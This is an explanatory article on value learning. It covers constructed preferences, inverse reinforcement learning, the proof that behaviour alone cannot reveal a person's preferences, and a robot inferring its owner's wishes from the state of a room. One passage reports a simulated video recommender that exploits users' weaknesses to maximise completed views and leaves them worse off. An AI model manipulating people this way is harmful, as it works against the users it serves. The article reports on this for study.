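# Inferring People's Implicit Preferences: What Data Can Show and Where Human Participation Is Needed

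## What an implicit preference is and how machines try to learn it

Value learning is the area of AI research that studies how machines can infer what people want, so that nobody has to write it all down. Much of what people want is implicit, meaning they have not stated it.

Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant to book a train to another city on Friday morning. The assistant buys the cheapest ticket, which gives her six minutes to change trains halfway. She misses the connection, arrives an hour late and is annoyed. She makes an effort to avoid arriving late, but she had never told the assistant this.

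"Implicit" can mean three things here. She may have already held the preference but left it out because it seemed obvious, in which case the assistant could have learned it by asking one question. She may be able to choose between two itineraries at once but unable to explain how she weighs the length of the change, the size of the station and the importance of the appointment. Or she may have had no view on whether a safer connection is worth another £12 until a booking screen showed the two tickets side by side, in which case the assistant had no preference to discover beforehand.

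Researchers commonly sort preferences by how they reach the system, according to the survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026): a user specifies an explicit preference directly, while the system infers an implicit one from behaviour or context. This definition doesn't separate preferences a person already has in mind from those that come up only when something prompts them, a difference that greatly affects an assistant's chances. *AcCoRD* (2026) tests shopping and travel assistants on both kinds, using simulated users. These users hold some preferences without mentioning them, such as a shoe size, and express others only once the assistant mentions a feature, such as a carbon-fibre plate in a running shoe. In shopping, the best of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 0.80 out of 1 on the first kind and 0.23 on the second. In travel the gap was smaller, 0.88 against 0.65.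 The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the simulated users follow a script, so no one in the test actually formed a preference. The low score does show that general questions didn't reveal the second kind of preference and that the assistants had to bring up the right feature themselves.

When a user doesn't state a preference and an assistant neither asks about it nor infers it, what the assistant buys depends on the model's own tendencies. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 language models the same hotel-booking tasks in New York, and the average price of the rooms each model booked ranged from $247 to $393 a night.

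### Preferences that people make up when asked

Psychologists use the term "constructed preference" for a preference that a person forms at the moment of being asked. The classic evidence is about gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of bets. In one pair, the "P bet" gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The "$ bet" gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets have almost the same average payoff, a little under $4.

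The students first said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Of the 173 students, 127 put the higher price on the $ bet in every pair where they had chosen the P bet, even though someone who prefers the P bet ought to want more money for it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that people use different mental processes to answer the two questions. A person naming a price starts from the amount to win, $16, and adjusts it downward for the poor odds, but usually not far enough. A person choosing between two bets has no such starting point, so the odds influence the decision more. Indifference does not explain the result, because the students rated how strongly they preferred their chosen bets, and the ratings were as high where they later reversed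 themselves as where they did not.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, replicated the reversal in a Las Vegas casino, with a professional dealer and players betting their own cash. Among the attractive bets, players chose the P bet 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they then priced the $ bet higher. The opposite reversal occurred in only 10% of the cases where it was possible.

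Economists did not like this finding. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) recounts how David Grether and Charles Plott designed an experiment to address thirteen possible flaws in the psychologists' work and still found reversals. Reversals also persisted when others raised the stakes or put the cash on the desk in front of participants. A market with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency finally eliminated them. So people can learn to answer consistently about bets, but it is harder to say whether the market uncovered an existing preference or trained a new one, and few everyday decisions come with that kind of training.

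Not every preference is created by the question. The traveller would presumably dislike arriving an hour late however she was asked. Slovic applies the constructive view only to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, homes or surgery. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists some signs of a genuine preference, none of which a single answer can show: it is stable over time, survives a change of wording, fits with the person's related attitudes and predicts what they actually choose.

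### Working backwards from behaviour

To learn a person's preferences, a machine needs a way to represent them. This is usually a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how much the person wants it. A policy specifies what an agent does in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. This works well for chess, where a win can score 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, but nobody has a similar list of scores for what makes a train journey good.

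Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and learns behaviour that maximises it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In most methods, the program guesses a reward function, works out how someone with that reward function would behave, compares the result with what the person did, then adjusts the guess and repeats.

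Inferring a preference is harder than copying behaviour, but a copy covers only situations like those already observed. If the timetable changes, "take the 7:10" is useless, while "avoid tight connections" still applies. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) identifies Google Maps as the largest published use of IRL so far. Its developers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery, without travellers having to explain their preferences. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

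Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A traveller who always takes the 7:10 train may care about arriving on time, getting a seat, or visiting the coffee stand that opens at seven. A reward function that assigns every train the same value also fits, because it makes every choice optimal. More data can help test some explanations, for example by showing which train the traveller takes after the coffee stand closes, but it does not remove the problem. There is a proof that people's preferences cannot be inferred from behaviour alone, without assumptions about how people err.

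### What a 73% choice rate can mean

People are also inconsistent. The same traveller, offered the same two trains on different days, will sometimes take the other one, and a learner that assumed perfect choices would find no sensible reward function to fit her. The standard remedy is noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, with random errors. If u(a) is the utility of option a, meaning how much the person values it, then

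P(a) is proportional to exp(β·u(a)).

To turn this into a probability, divide by the sum of the same expression over all the options. The number β says how reliably the person picks what they value more. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come ever closer to always taking the best option. With only two options, a and b, the formula becomes

P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(u(a) − u(b)))).

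Economists have long used the same formula, which they call the logit model. They usually attribute the randomness in people's choices to factors the observer cannot see, such as the weather, while AI researchers tend to treat it as error.

Suppose a is the punctual train and b the cheap one. If β = 1 and the utility gap is 1, the traveller takes the punctual train with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. A second traveller with β = 2 and a gap of 0.5 takes it with the same probability. This traveller cares half as much about the difference between the trains but, for any given gap, chooses the preferred option more reliably. Observing this choice repeatedly cannot distinguish the two travellers, because β and the gap enter the formula only as a product, which is 1 in both cases.

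This does not affect one person's trade-offs as long as her β stays fixed, because β cancels out. If ten minutes less delay sways her choices as much as £4 off the fare, she values those ten minutes at £4 whatever β is. It is a problem when comparing different people, or the same person at different times. An assistant booking one train for both travellers cannot tell from their records which of them cares more about punctuality. If one traveller's choices became more erratic in the evening, it also cannot tell whether she cares less about punctuality at night or was tired.

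The conclusion also depends on an assumption about the shape of the noise. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) point out in *Time Will Tell* that without one, even a 73% choice rate does not establish which train she prefers. She might slightly prefer the punctual train on most mornings but strongly prefer the cheap one on the rest, and so value the cheap one more on average. They propose recording how long she takes to choose, since people decide faster when the difference in value is large. If she had rare but strong preferences for the cheap train, she would tend to choose it quickly on those mornings.

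Their exact condition is that, within any given decision time, the share of her cheap-train decisions she has finished must be at most p/(1−p) times the share of her punctual-train decisions she has finished, where p is how often she picks the punctual train. At 73%, that factor is about 2.7. If the condition holds, she values the punctual train at least as much as the cheap one, whatever the shape of the noise. This assumes that decision times track the strength of her preference. A booking app may not be able to rely on that if she is doing something else, such as making breakfast, while it times her.

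### Every input as a choice

Besides watching people choose, a machine can learn from their corrections, their instructions and their decisions to switch it off. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes treating all of these as choices from a set of options, made according to the noisy-rationality formula. To use an input this way, the learner needs to know which options the person had and what robot behaviour each option stands for. The paper calls this mapping from options to behaviour the grounding.

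| What the person does | Options the person had | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two robot behaviours | The two behaviours | The behaviours themselves |
| Demonstrates a task | Every way of doing it they could have shown | The demonstrated path itself |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push they could have given | The robot's path, bent to pass through the new point |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off, or doing nothing | Stopping where it is, or carrying on |
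| Leaves a room in some state | Every state they could have left it in | The past actions that lead to that state |

Switching a robot off stops it, but interpreted as a choice, it is also evidence that the person would rather have the robot stand still than finish what it was doing. The robot can apply that lesson elsewhere. Instructions can be interpreted the same way. A robot that never moves obeys "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stay put would have said so. The fact that they didn't is evidence that they don't want it to stay still.

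The learner then applies Bayes' rule. It starts with a range of possible reward functions and, after each input, gives more weight to those under which the person's choice was likely. It combines different kinds of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were most useful at the start, when the robot had little information about the reward, and comparisons worked better later for fine-tuning.

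What the learner infers depends on the set of options, though, and for most inputs nobody records that set, so the learner has to guess it. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. Similarly, if the booking app lists only the three cheapest trains, all with bad connections, and the learner assumes the traveller saw all twelve, it will conclude that she doesn't mind being late.

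Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes with simulated people in small grid worlds. Many were harmless because the robot still chose the same plan. Others were very harmful, and in the extreme case the robot learned the opposite of the truth. A robot can detect the mistake when someone picks an option it had ruled out. The peanut purchase didn't reveal the mistake because the packet she bought was on both lists.

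A further assumption is that one reward function lies behind every kind of input, which the gambling experiments call into question. Choosing a bet and pricing a bet are both choices in Jeon and colleagues' sense, but a learner that pools them gets conflicting evidence, because choosing favours the P bet and pricing favours the $ bet. It could treat the conflict as noise by giving the choices a very low β, as if people had chosen almost at random. That is hard to reconcile with the students' own ratings, most of which were well above "slight". The alternative is that there was no single number to recover, in which case estimating β more carefully would not help.

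### How people take part

Methods of value learning differ in how much participation they require from the person, and some require none. For example, an assistant can book the train that most travellers would want, or a robot can study a room for signs of what its absent owner prefers.

Machines can also learn from passive traces, the records people leave while doing something else. In *Behavior2Trip* (2026), a benchmark built on data from a large Chinese travel platform, an assistant has to plan a trip from a user's past actions, about 40 on average, without asking anything. Such a record could well show that a traveller avoids tight connections, but it cannot contain a preference she has not yet formed.

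Labelling takes deliberate effort. People rate outputs or say which of two is better, often as paid work, and developers use their answers to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an output. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes that such judgments are easier to give than demonstrations, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. For example, a traveller who sprints for the 7:10 every morning may not want an assistant to plan trips that require sprinting. Comparisons also suit preferences that are hard to put into words, since the person only has to recognise the better option.

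In joint action, a person and a machine work on a task together, and the machine learns from the person's actions and corrections. Asking questions is more direct. The assistant can ask the traveller whether a late arrival would matter, which works well if the traveller already knows.

If she does not, the remaining option is reflective dialogue, in which she hears what the options involve, weighs them and forms a view during the conversation. The assistant can change her answer by what it mentions first and how it describes the £12. Slovic cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean on the same difficulty in medicine, where a doctor who explains the treatments is already helping to construct the patient's preference. MacLean advises doctors to do this consciously and without dominating the patient, though he gives no simple guidelines.

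## A proof that behaviour alone does not reveal what people want

In a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that nobody knew how to work out what a person wants, even with unlimited computing power and a table listing what she would do next after any sequence of things she might see or hear. He argued that this was true even for a person making simple decisions in a toy world. He called the problem "easy" because it removes the usual obstacles of too little data and computing power, and because a rough approximation to what she wants would count as a solution.

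Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that such a table fits every possible reward function. They also argued that choosing the simplest explanation, which often helps scientists whose data fit many theories, does not help here. They proved part of this second argument and conjectured the rest.

### A person as a planner and a reward function

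Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair. The reward function R takes values between −1 and 1. The planner p is whatever turns R into behaviour, including the person's biases, habits and lapses. Together they produce the policy π:

p(R) = π.

The observer knows π perfectly and knows how the world responds to each action. Watching for longer adds nothing, because the observer can already predict everything the person will do. The task is to recover p and R from π. A pair (p, R) is compatible if it reproduces π exactly.

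The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always outputs that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial. Inferring a reward function from a policy alone is like having to name two numbers when you know only that they add up to 12.

The same gap appears in Bayesian learning, because how likely a policy is under a given reward function depends on the planner:

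P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p), summed over all planners p.

The left-hand side can't be calculated without P(p), a prior over planners, which are the ways people might turn what they want into actions. Assuming noisy rationality is one way to supply this prior, and it assigns all the probability to a single family of planners.

The theorem still applies if the observer asks the person what she wants, because her answer is also an action and is already in the table. The observer can treat "I'd rather be asleep" as evidence that she would rather be asleep only by assuming that she tends to say what she wants. That assumption is usually sensible, but it does not come from the table.

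### Five readings of a midnight scroller

Dana is in bed at midnight, watching short videos on her phone, with an alarm set for 6:30. Most nights she keeps watching until about one, and in the morning she tells a colleague that she wishes she had gone to sleep. Most people would conclude that she enjoys the videos, cares more about sleep and finds it hard to stop. Armstrong and Mindermann's construction gives three "degenerate" pairs that predict exactly the same behaviour.

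In the fully rational reading, the reward function gives 1 to whatever Dana does in each situation and 0 to every alternative, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Scrolling at midnight, dragging herself out of bed, and telling her colleague that she regrets the scrolling all score 1, so under this reading none of her actions is a mistake.

The fully anti-rational reading flips the signs, so whatever Dana does scores −1, the alternatives score 0, and the planner picks the lowest score. This reading implies that Dana hates the videos, every meal she has ever chosen and every friend she has called.

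It is also possible that Dana wants nothing. In that case, every action scores 0, and the planner outputs her actual behaviour whatever the scores, so she scrolls without any goal.

Reversing both the reward function and the planner in the ordinary reading gives another reading, in which Dana wants to be exhausted. Her planner usually leads her to act against what she wants, but it lapses at midnight and she ends up exhausted.

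| Reading | What Dana wants | What a helpful assistant would do at midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Sleep, and some videos | Help her put the phone down |
| Fully rational | To scroll, then to be tired and complain | Play the next video |
| Fully anti-rational | Anything except what she does | Stop her, now and for the rest of the day |
| Wants nothing | Nothing | Anything, since no action is better than another |
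| Mirror image | Exhaustion, and no videos | Keep her awake some other way |

No test of predictive accuracy can separate these readings, because all five make the same predictions. Christiano makes the related point that an AI system meant to do better than the people it learns from needs a model of their errors, which he calls "the main affair." An assistant that imitated Dana perfectly would scroll until one, as she does. To do better, it needs to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes.

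### How badly an assistant could do

The regret of a policy is the gap between the reward it collects and the reward that the best policy would have collected. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on regret from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who proved it in 2017 for machines that receive a corrupted reward signal. Whatever policy π an assistant follows, there is a reward function for which

Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · (the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function).

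The factor of one half comes from considering the reward function R with the widest gap, M, between its best and worst policies. The assistant's policy scores somewhere between the two. If it scores closer to the worst, its regret under R is at least M/2. If it scores closer to the best, its regret is at least M/2 under −R, because the worst policy under R is the best under −R. Dana's behaviour cannot rule out either R or −R.

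So helping Dana to sleep is close to ideal if she wants sleep and close to the worst option if she wants exhaustion. This worst case does not mean that an assistant will probably do that badly. Almost everyone would find it absurd that Dana wants exhaustion, and an assistant that gives this a tiny probability will usually do fine. But the assistant must base that probability on something other than Dana's behaviour.

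### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Many curves pass through any set of data points, and scientists usually prefer the simplest one. Preferring the simplest explanation might also work for inferring what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. If the ordinary interpretation of Dana's behaviour had a much shorter program than the alternatives, a learner that favours short programs would choose it.

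Their argument against this has four steps:

1. Any compatible pair already contains the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A short instruction, such as "give 1 to whatever the policy does", turns the policy into one of the degenerate pairs. So those pairs are barely more complex than the policy.
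3. It follows that all three degenerate pairs are within a small constant, c, of the simplest compatible pair.
4. Reversing both signs also takes a short instruction, so the mirror image of any pair is at most c longer than the original.

The proofs of all four steps assume that the programming language is "c-reasonable", meaning that operations such as running a planner, flipping a sign or picking the largest number add no more than c to a program's length. Ordinary languages appear to meet this condition easily. However, someone could design a language that does not, in which the program for the ordinary reading is the single character "0" and every other pair takes an enormous program. The ordinary reading would then be the simplest, but only because the designer had built that answer into the language. What makes a language reasonable in general is an open question.

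The further claim, that the ordinary reading is more complex than the degenerate ones, is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann could not state it precisely enough to prove, since a precise definition of a reasonable reading would probably solve the original problem. They offer three kinds of evidence:

- A full account of someone's mistakes needs a great deal of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. It isn't enough to know that this bias exists. The account also has to specify why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in each person.
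- Judgments about rationality vary. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and people who heard an argument about a well-known gambling puzzle sometimes changed their minds about which answer was rational.
- People have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for separating wants from mistakes.

The conjecture matters because "within c" can allow a large difference in weight. A typical simplicity prior halves a pair's weight for every extra bit in its program, so a pair that is 20 bits longer gets about a millionth of the weight. If the ordinary reading were the simplest of all by 20 bits, the learner would choose it with confidence, and the proved steps would rule this out only if c were smaller than 20.

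The conjecture could also be false. The shortest program for Dana's behaviour may store her wants and weaknesses in separate lists, because her brain works that way. But the lists would not be labelled, so someone would still have to decide which part of the program counts as wanting.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the labelling problem with a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house against Bob. Only one unlikely hand beats hers, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. These two reward functions are opposites, and the call is consistent with both. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could show which one she has, provided that variables with names like "card estimate" represented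 what their names suggest, but a brain has no variable names to read.

Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the degenerate pairs about as simple as before. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate pair has a trivial planner or a trivial reward function. Requiring the planner and reward function to be equally complex would still let a learner treat Dana as fully rational in half of all situations and as wanting nothing in the rest.

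### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People judge what others want all the time, and their judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn by observation. They use the term "normative assumptions" for these beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. In Dana's case, one such assumption is that a regret she repeats every morning is better evidence of what she wants than a tap on the screen at midnight.

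Gorman and Armstrong (2022) later put this in machine learning terms in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*. An unsupervised system looks for patterns in unlabelled data, while a semi-supervised system also has a few labelled examples. They argue that learning what people value has to be at least semi-supervised, with normative assumptions as the labels. One such assumption is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is a bad thing. Others rank preferences, such as "moral values are more important than taste-based preferences", or cover how to extend preferences to new situations.

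Developers may add such assumptions without noticing. A team that wants to remove clickbait from a feed has to decide which clicks people would regret. Every label the team gives an example is a judgment about what users want, though labelling can feel like routine data cleaning. Gorman and Armstrong think nobody could write out the full list of assumptions by hand. They expect developers to try some, see what the system does and revise them.

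Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a few minimal assumptions, plus enough data, would be sufficient to infer what people want. Whether they are right is mostly a practical question, and several groups have tried to find out how much the data can reveal.

### Learning people's biases from data

One could try to learn the planner instead of assuming it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated agents that moved around a 14-by-14 grid with walls, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident about where a move would take them, or prone to temptation. The "naive" agent is a lot like Dana. It sets off for a large reward, passes a smaller one on the way and stays there. Each type also had a noisy version, which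 made twelve agents in all.

The planner was a neural network that took in a grid and a reward function and predicted the agent's behaviour. The researchers knew they needed some assumptions, so they chose weak ones. Both methods assumed that an agent plans the same way on similar grids. One method first trained the planner on 7,000 grids with known rewards, then inferred the rewards on another 1,000. The other used no known rewards. It first trained the network to imitate a perfect agent, on the assumption that the real agent was fairly competent, and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations.

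Shah and colleagues scored each method by having a perfect planner act on the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the available true reward it collected.

| Method | Average share of the true reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the agent is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from grids with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
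| Learn planner and rewards together, with no starting point | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the impossibility theorem, because the system found an explanation of the agents' behaviour that was good for prediction but almost useless for helping them. Without the assumption of competence, it collected almost none of the reward, yet it predicted the agents' actions on new grids better than any other version. For the perfect agent, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, against 63.6% for the version that started near optimal.

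The learning methods beat the two fixed assumptions on average, but the neural network planned inaccurately. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning procedure that assumed optimality, the score for the perfect agent rose from about 87% to 98.1%. The exact procedure also did better than both learning methods on all the biased agents without noise, even though it wrongly assumed they were optimal. It was unreliable with noisy agents and scored below 9% for two of them. Better networks could reduce the loss in score that comes from learning the planner, but the methods would still need to know some rewards in advance or assume competence. The experiment also had no human participants, and Shah and colleagues describe the assumption of one bias across many tasks as very strong. Dana, for example, may lack self-control with her phone but not with money.

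Even if this approach works, a system that can identify people's weaknesses can also exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos a day. Half of each video's features appealed to the user's tastes, and half exploited weaknesses, for instance through cliffhangers. A system with information about both, designed to maximise completed views, got users to finish about 77% of its videos but left them worse off than if they had done something else. A system that always chose the video the user would like best got only about 46% finished but left users better off. This result follows largely from the simulation's design, in which users gain nothing from having their weaknesses exploited. Still, a video app could use information about why Dana can't stop at midnight to keep her watching, just as an assistant could use it to help her sleep.

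### How far a few assumptions go

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) presents a more recent method that needs weaker assumptions. Someone specifies how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best possible behaviour, and the method works with the set of reward functions consistent with those limits, without assuming a particular kind of noise or bias.

The assumption that Dana falls only slightly short of the best she could do by her own preferences rules out the anti-rational reading, in which she always does the worst thing available. It does not rule out the fully rational reading or the reading in which she wants nothing and every outcome is worth zero, because her shortfall is zero in both. The paper has separate strategies for choosing among the remaining reward functions. The assumption is also normative, because Dana's behaviour cannot show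 how far she falls short until someone has decided what she wants.

Stronger assumptions about the planner narrow the possibilities further. Most methods use one of three standard models, in which the person is optimal, is noisily rational, or follows "maximal causal entropy", meaning they favour plans that leave room for random variation. A traveller of the last kind might take a direct train over a slightly faster route with several changes, because one slip on the faster route would cause a long delay. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions cannot be told apart under each model. Under all three, the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the machine uses the learned reward in the environment where it learned it, but this is not guaranteed in a new environment.

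For behaviour of the entropy type, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes exactly what the data cannot determine: the rewards in situations the person never encounters, and any "potential shaping", which moves reward from one moment to another without changing which plans are best.

A train example shows why potential shaping matters. Suppose a traveller misses a tight connection half the time and loses 10 points of reward each time she does. A learner could record −10 for missing the connection, or −5 for boarding the train and nothing for the miss. Both average −5 per trip, so her behaviour fits both equally well. Then the railway starts holding connecting trains, and she would miss only one in ten. Her average loss would fall to 1 point, but a learner that recorded −5 for boarding would still steer her away from the train.

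All of this assumes that the model of the person is correct. Skalse and Abate find that the standard models are robust to some errors but very sensitive to others. Even a mild error about how the world responds to actions, or about the person's discount factor (the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay), can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

Dana's case shows how a small error in estimating her discount factor can lead to a large error in estimating what she wants. Suppose that at midnight she is equally drawn to watching one more video and to feeling fresh at seven, 420 minutes later. If her discount factor is 0.999 per minute, feeling fresh at seven counts for about 66% of its full value at midnight, so it must be worth about 1.5 times as much to her as the video. If the factor is 0.99, it counts for about 1.5% of its full value, so it must be worth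 about 68 times as much. The two factors differ by less than 1%, but an assistant would treat Dana very differently depending on which one it assumed.

More accurate models of behaviour did reduce the error in the inferred reward in experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), which Skalse and Abate cite. Christiano accepts that simple models of human error are good enough in narrow domains where people behave fairly rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

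### People who are still learning

The models so far treat a person's policy as fixed, but someone new to a film service may watch a bit of everything before discovering that she likes thrillers. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied what an observer can infer about such a person from her choices alone in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*.

The paper compares two kinds of learner. A "no-regret" learner may start badly, but her average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. An observer can learn which option is best for her but, in general, nothing more. The proof uses a viewer who picks a thriller every time. She might love thrillers and dislike everything else, or she might like all genres equally. Her choices are optimal in both cases, so the observer cannot learn how she would rank a comedy against a documentary. To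 predict her favourite, the observer can guess that she will want whatever she chose last time, and this guess does almost as well as her own choices.

The other kind is a noisily rational learner whose estimates of what she likes become more accurate over time. She still sometimes chooses options she likes less, and how often she picks each option shows how much she likes it. Suppose she eventually chooses thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, and β is 1. The difference in reward is then ln(60/30), about 0.69, between thrillers and comedies, and ln(30/10), about 1.10, between comedies and documentaries. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this counting method recovers the whole reward function with an error that shrinks as long as she learns fast enough and keeps trying every option.

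An observer learns more from a person who keeps making mistakes than from one who always takes her favourite, because the second person never shows how she ranks the other options. But the method works only if the observer knows β and is right that the first person's errors follow this pattern.

Both models also assume that the person eventually learns what is good for her. Dana has scrolled at midnight for years and has had plenty of time to stop, so an observer who treats her as a no-regret learner has to conclude that scrolling is her best option. The models also assume that the reward function she discovers was fixed from the start. If she formed some of her tastes along the way, as people seem to do when they price unfamiliar bets, the observer's estimates have no fixed target to approach.

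### Inferring values from other values

People have preferences about far more things than they ever have the chance to act on. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Emmanuel Macron's cousin, who surely does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. We can infer this without having seen the cousin react to a scorpion, because scorpions threaten things that nearly everyone values, such as health.

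He proposes representing values as a network in which some outcomes matter because of their effect on others. An outcome's value is its worth in itself plus the difference it makes to everything else the person cares about. Suppose Miriam believes that a vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 10% to 4%, and that having flu is worth −100 to her. The vaccine reduces her expected loss from 10 to 4, so it is worth 6. A system that sees her get the injection could infer that she dislikes flu, and from that infer other things she probably wants, such as distance from a coughing passenger.

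This helps with preferences that go without saying, which behaviour often does not reveal. It does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann, and de Font-Reaulx treats the ambiguity of behaviour as a separate problem. The network depends on the assumption that people choose means that serve their ends. If the starting point is wrong, the mistake spreads through the network. An observer who took Miriam to be anti-rational would conclude that she wants flu and got vaccinated because she always works against herself. The observer would then infer that she also wants to sit beside the coughing passenger. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a system should do when a value depends on a false belief, as with someone who smokes because he thinks it is harmless. He offers an argument and a formula but no experiment.

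### What language models absorb from human text

Perhaps nobody needs to write the assumptions down. Human writing contains many judgments about what other people want and where they went wrong, so a language model trained on it could learn the assumptions people share. This would not contradict the theorem, because the model would learn from people's interpretations of behaviour as well as from the behaviour.

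*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence for this idea. In one test, a person picks one set of objects out of several, and the model infers from the choice how much the person likes each object. Across 47 such observations, GPT-4o's inferences correlated with those of human judges at 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. So by 2024 a model could interpret other people's choices much as people do, at least in this simple setting.

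The same researchers asked models to predict which of two gambles people would choose, using thousands of problems that real participants had answered. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always picking the gamble with the higher average payoff. People's actual choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. The more capable models tested generally predicted more rational choices. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were closer to what the human participants had chosen.

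Both results may have the same cause. Psychologists have found that people interpret each other's choices as more rational than they are, and the models seem to have learned to do the same. Agreement with human judges is therefore a weak test of whether a model has correctly inferred what someone wants. For example, if a person picks a gamble because she misjudged the odds, a human judge and a language model may both conclude that she likes risk.

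Dana is probably an easier case. Plenty of people have written that they wish they had put their phone down and gone to sleep, and few readers would take that to mean they wanted to be tired. A model trained on such text would probably treat what she wants in the morning as her real preference. It is less clear what the model should do when people's assumptions differ, as they did between the Americans and Indians who explained the same behaviour differently. A model can learn only the assumptions of people whose writing is in its training data, and the person it is meant to help may not share them.

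## A robot that infers wishes from the state of a room

Someone who walks into a room and finds an elaborate house of cards on the table will take care not to knock it down, even if they have never seen one before. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) uses this example to explain how people infer preferences from objects. Somebody must have put a lot of effort into stacking the cards, and presumably wants them to stay up.

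Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, wanted robots to make the same inference. They reasoned that a room people have lived in already reflects what they want, so a robot can learn from it before anyone demonstrates, rates or corrects anything. In their main example, a room's owner asks a robot to go to the purple door but forgets to mention the vase in the way. A robot rewarded only for reaching the door takes the shortest path and breaks the vase.

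The vase is still intact when the robot arrives, though, which is evidence that the owner wants it that way. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) argue in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* that she would have broken the vase if she had wanted it broken, and would probably have knocked it over by now if she hadn't cared. People easily forget to state such preferences because the room already satisfies them.

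### Adding up possible pasts

Shah and colleagues call their algorithm Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It describes each state s of the room by a list of features f(s), such as the number of broken vases. The reward is a weighted sum of the features,

r(s) = θ · f(s),

and the robot has to learn the weights θ. A negative weight on broken vases means that the owner dislikes them.

The robot observes a single state, s₀, which is the room as it stands when the robot starts work. It assumes that the owner has been acting there for T steps. A history τ is one full sequence of states and actions over those steps, and its probability is

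p(τ | θ) = p(first state) × the product, over all steps, of π(action | state, θ) · P(next state | state, action).

Here π is the owner's noisily rational policy, and P is the probability that an action has a given result. The robot did not see what happened, so it adds up every history that could have produced the room:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), summed over all histories τ that end in s₀.

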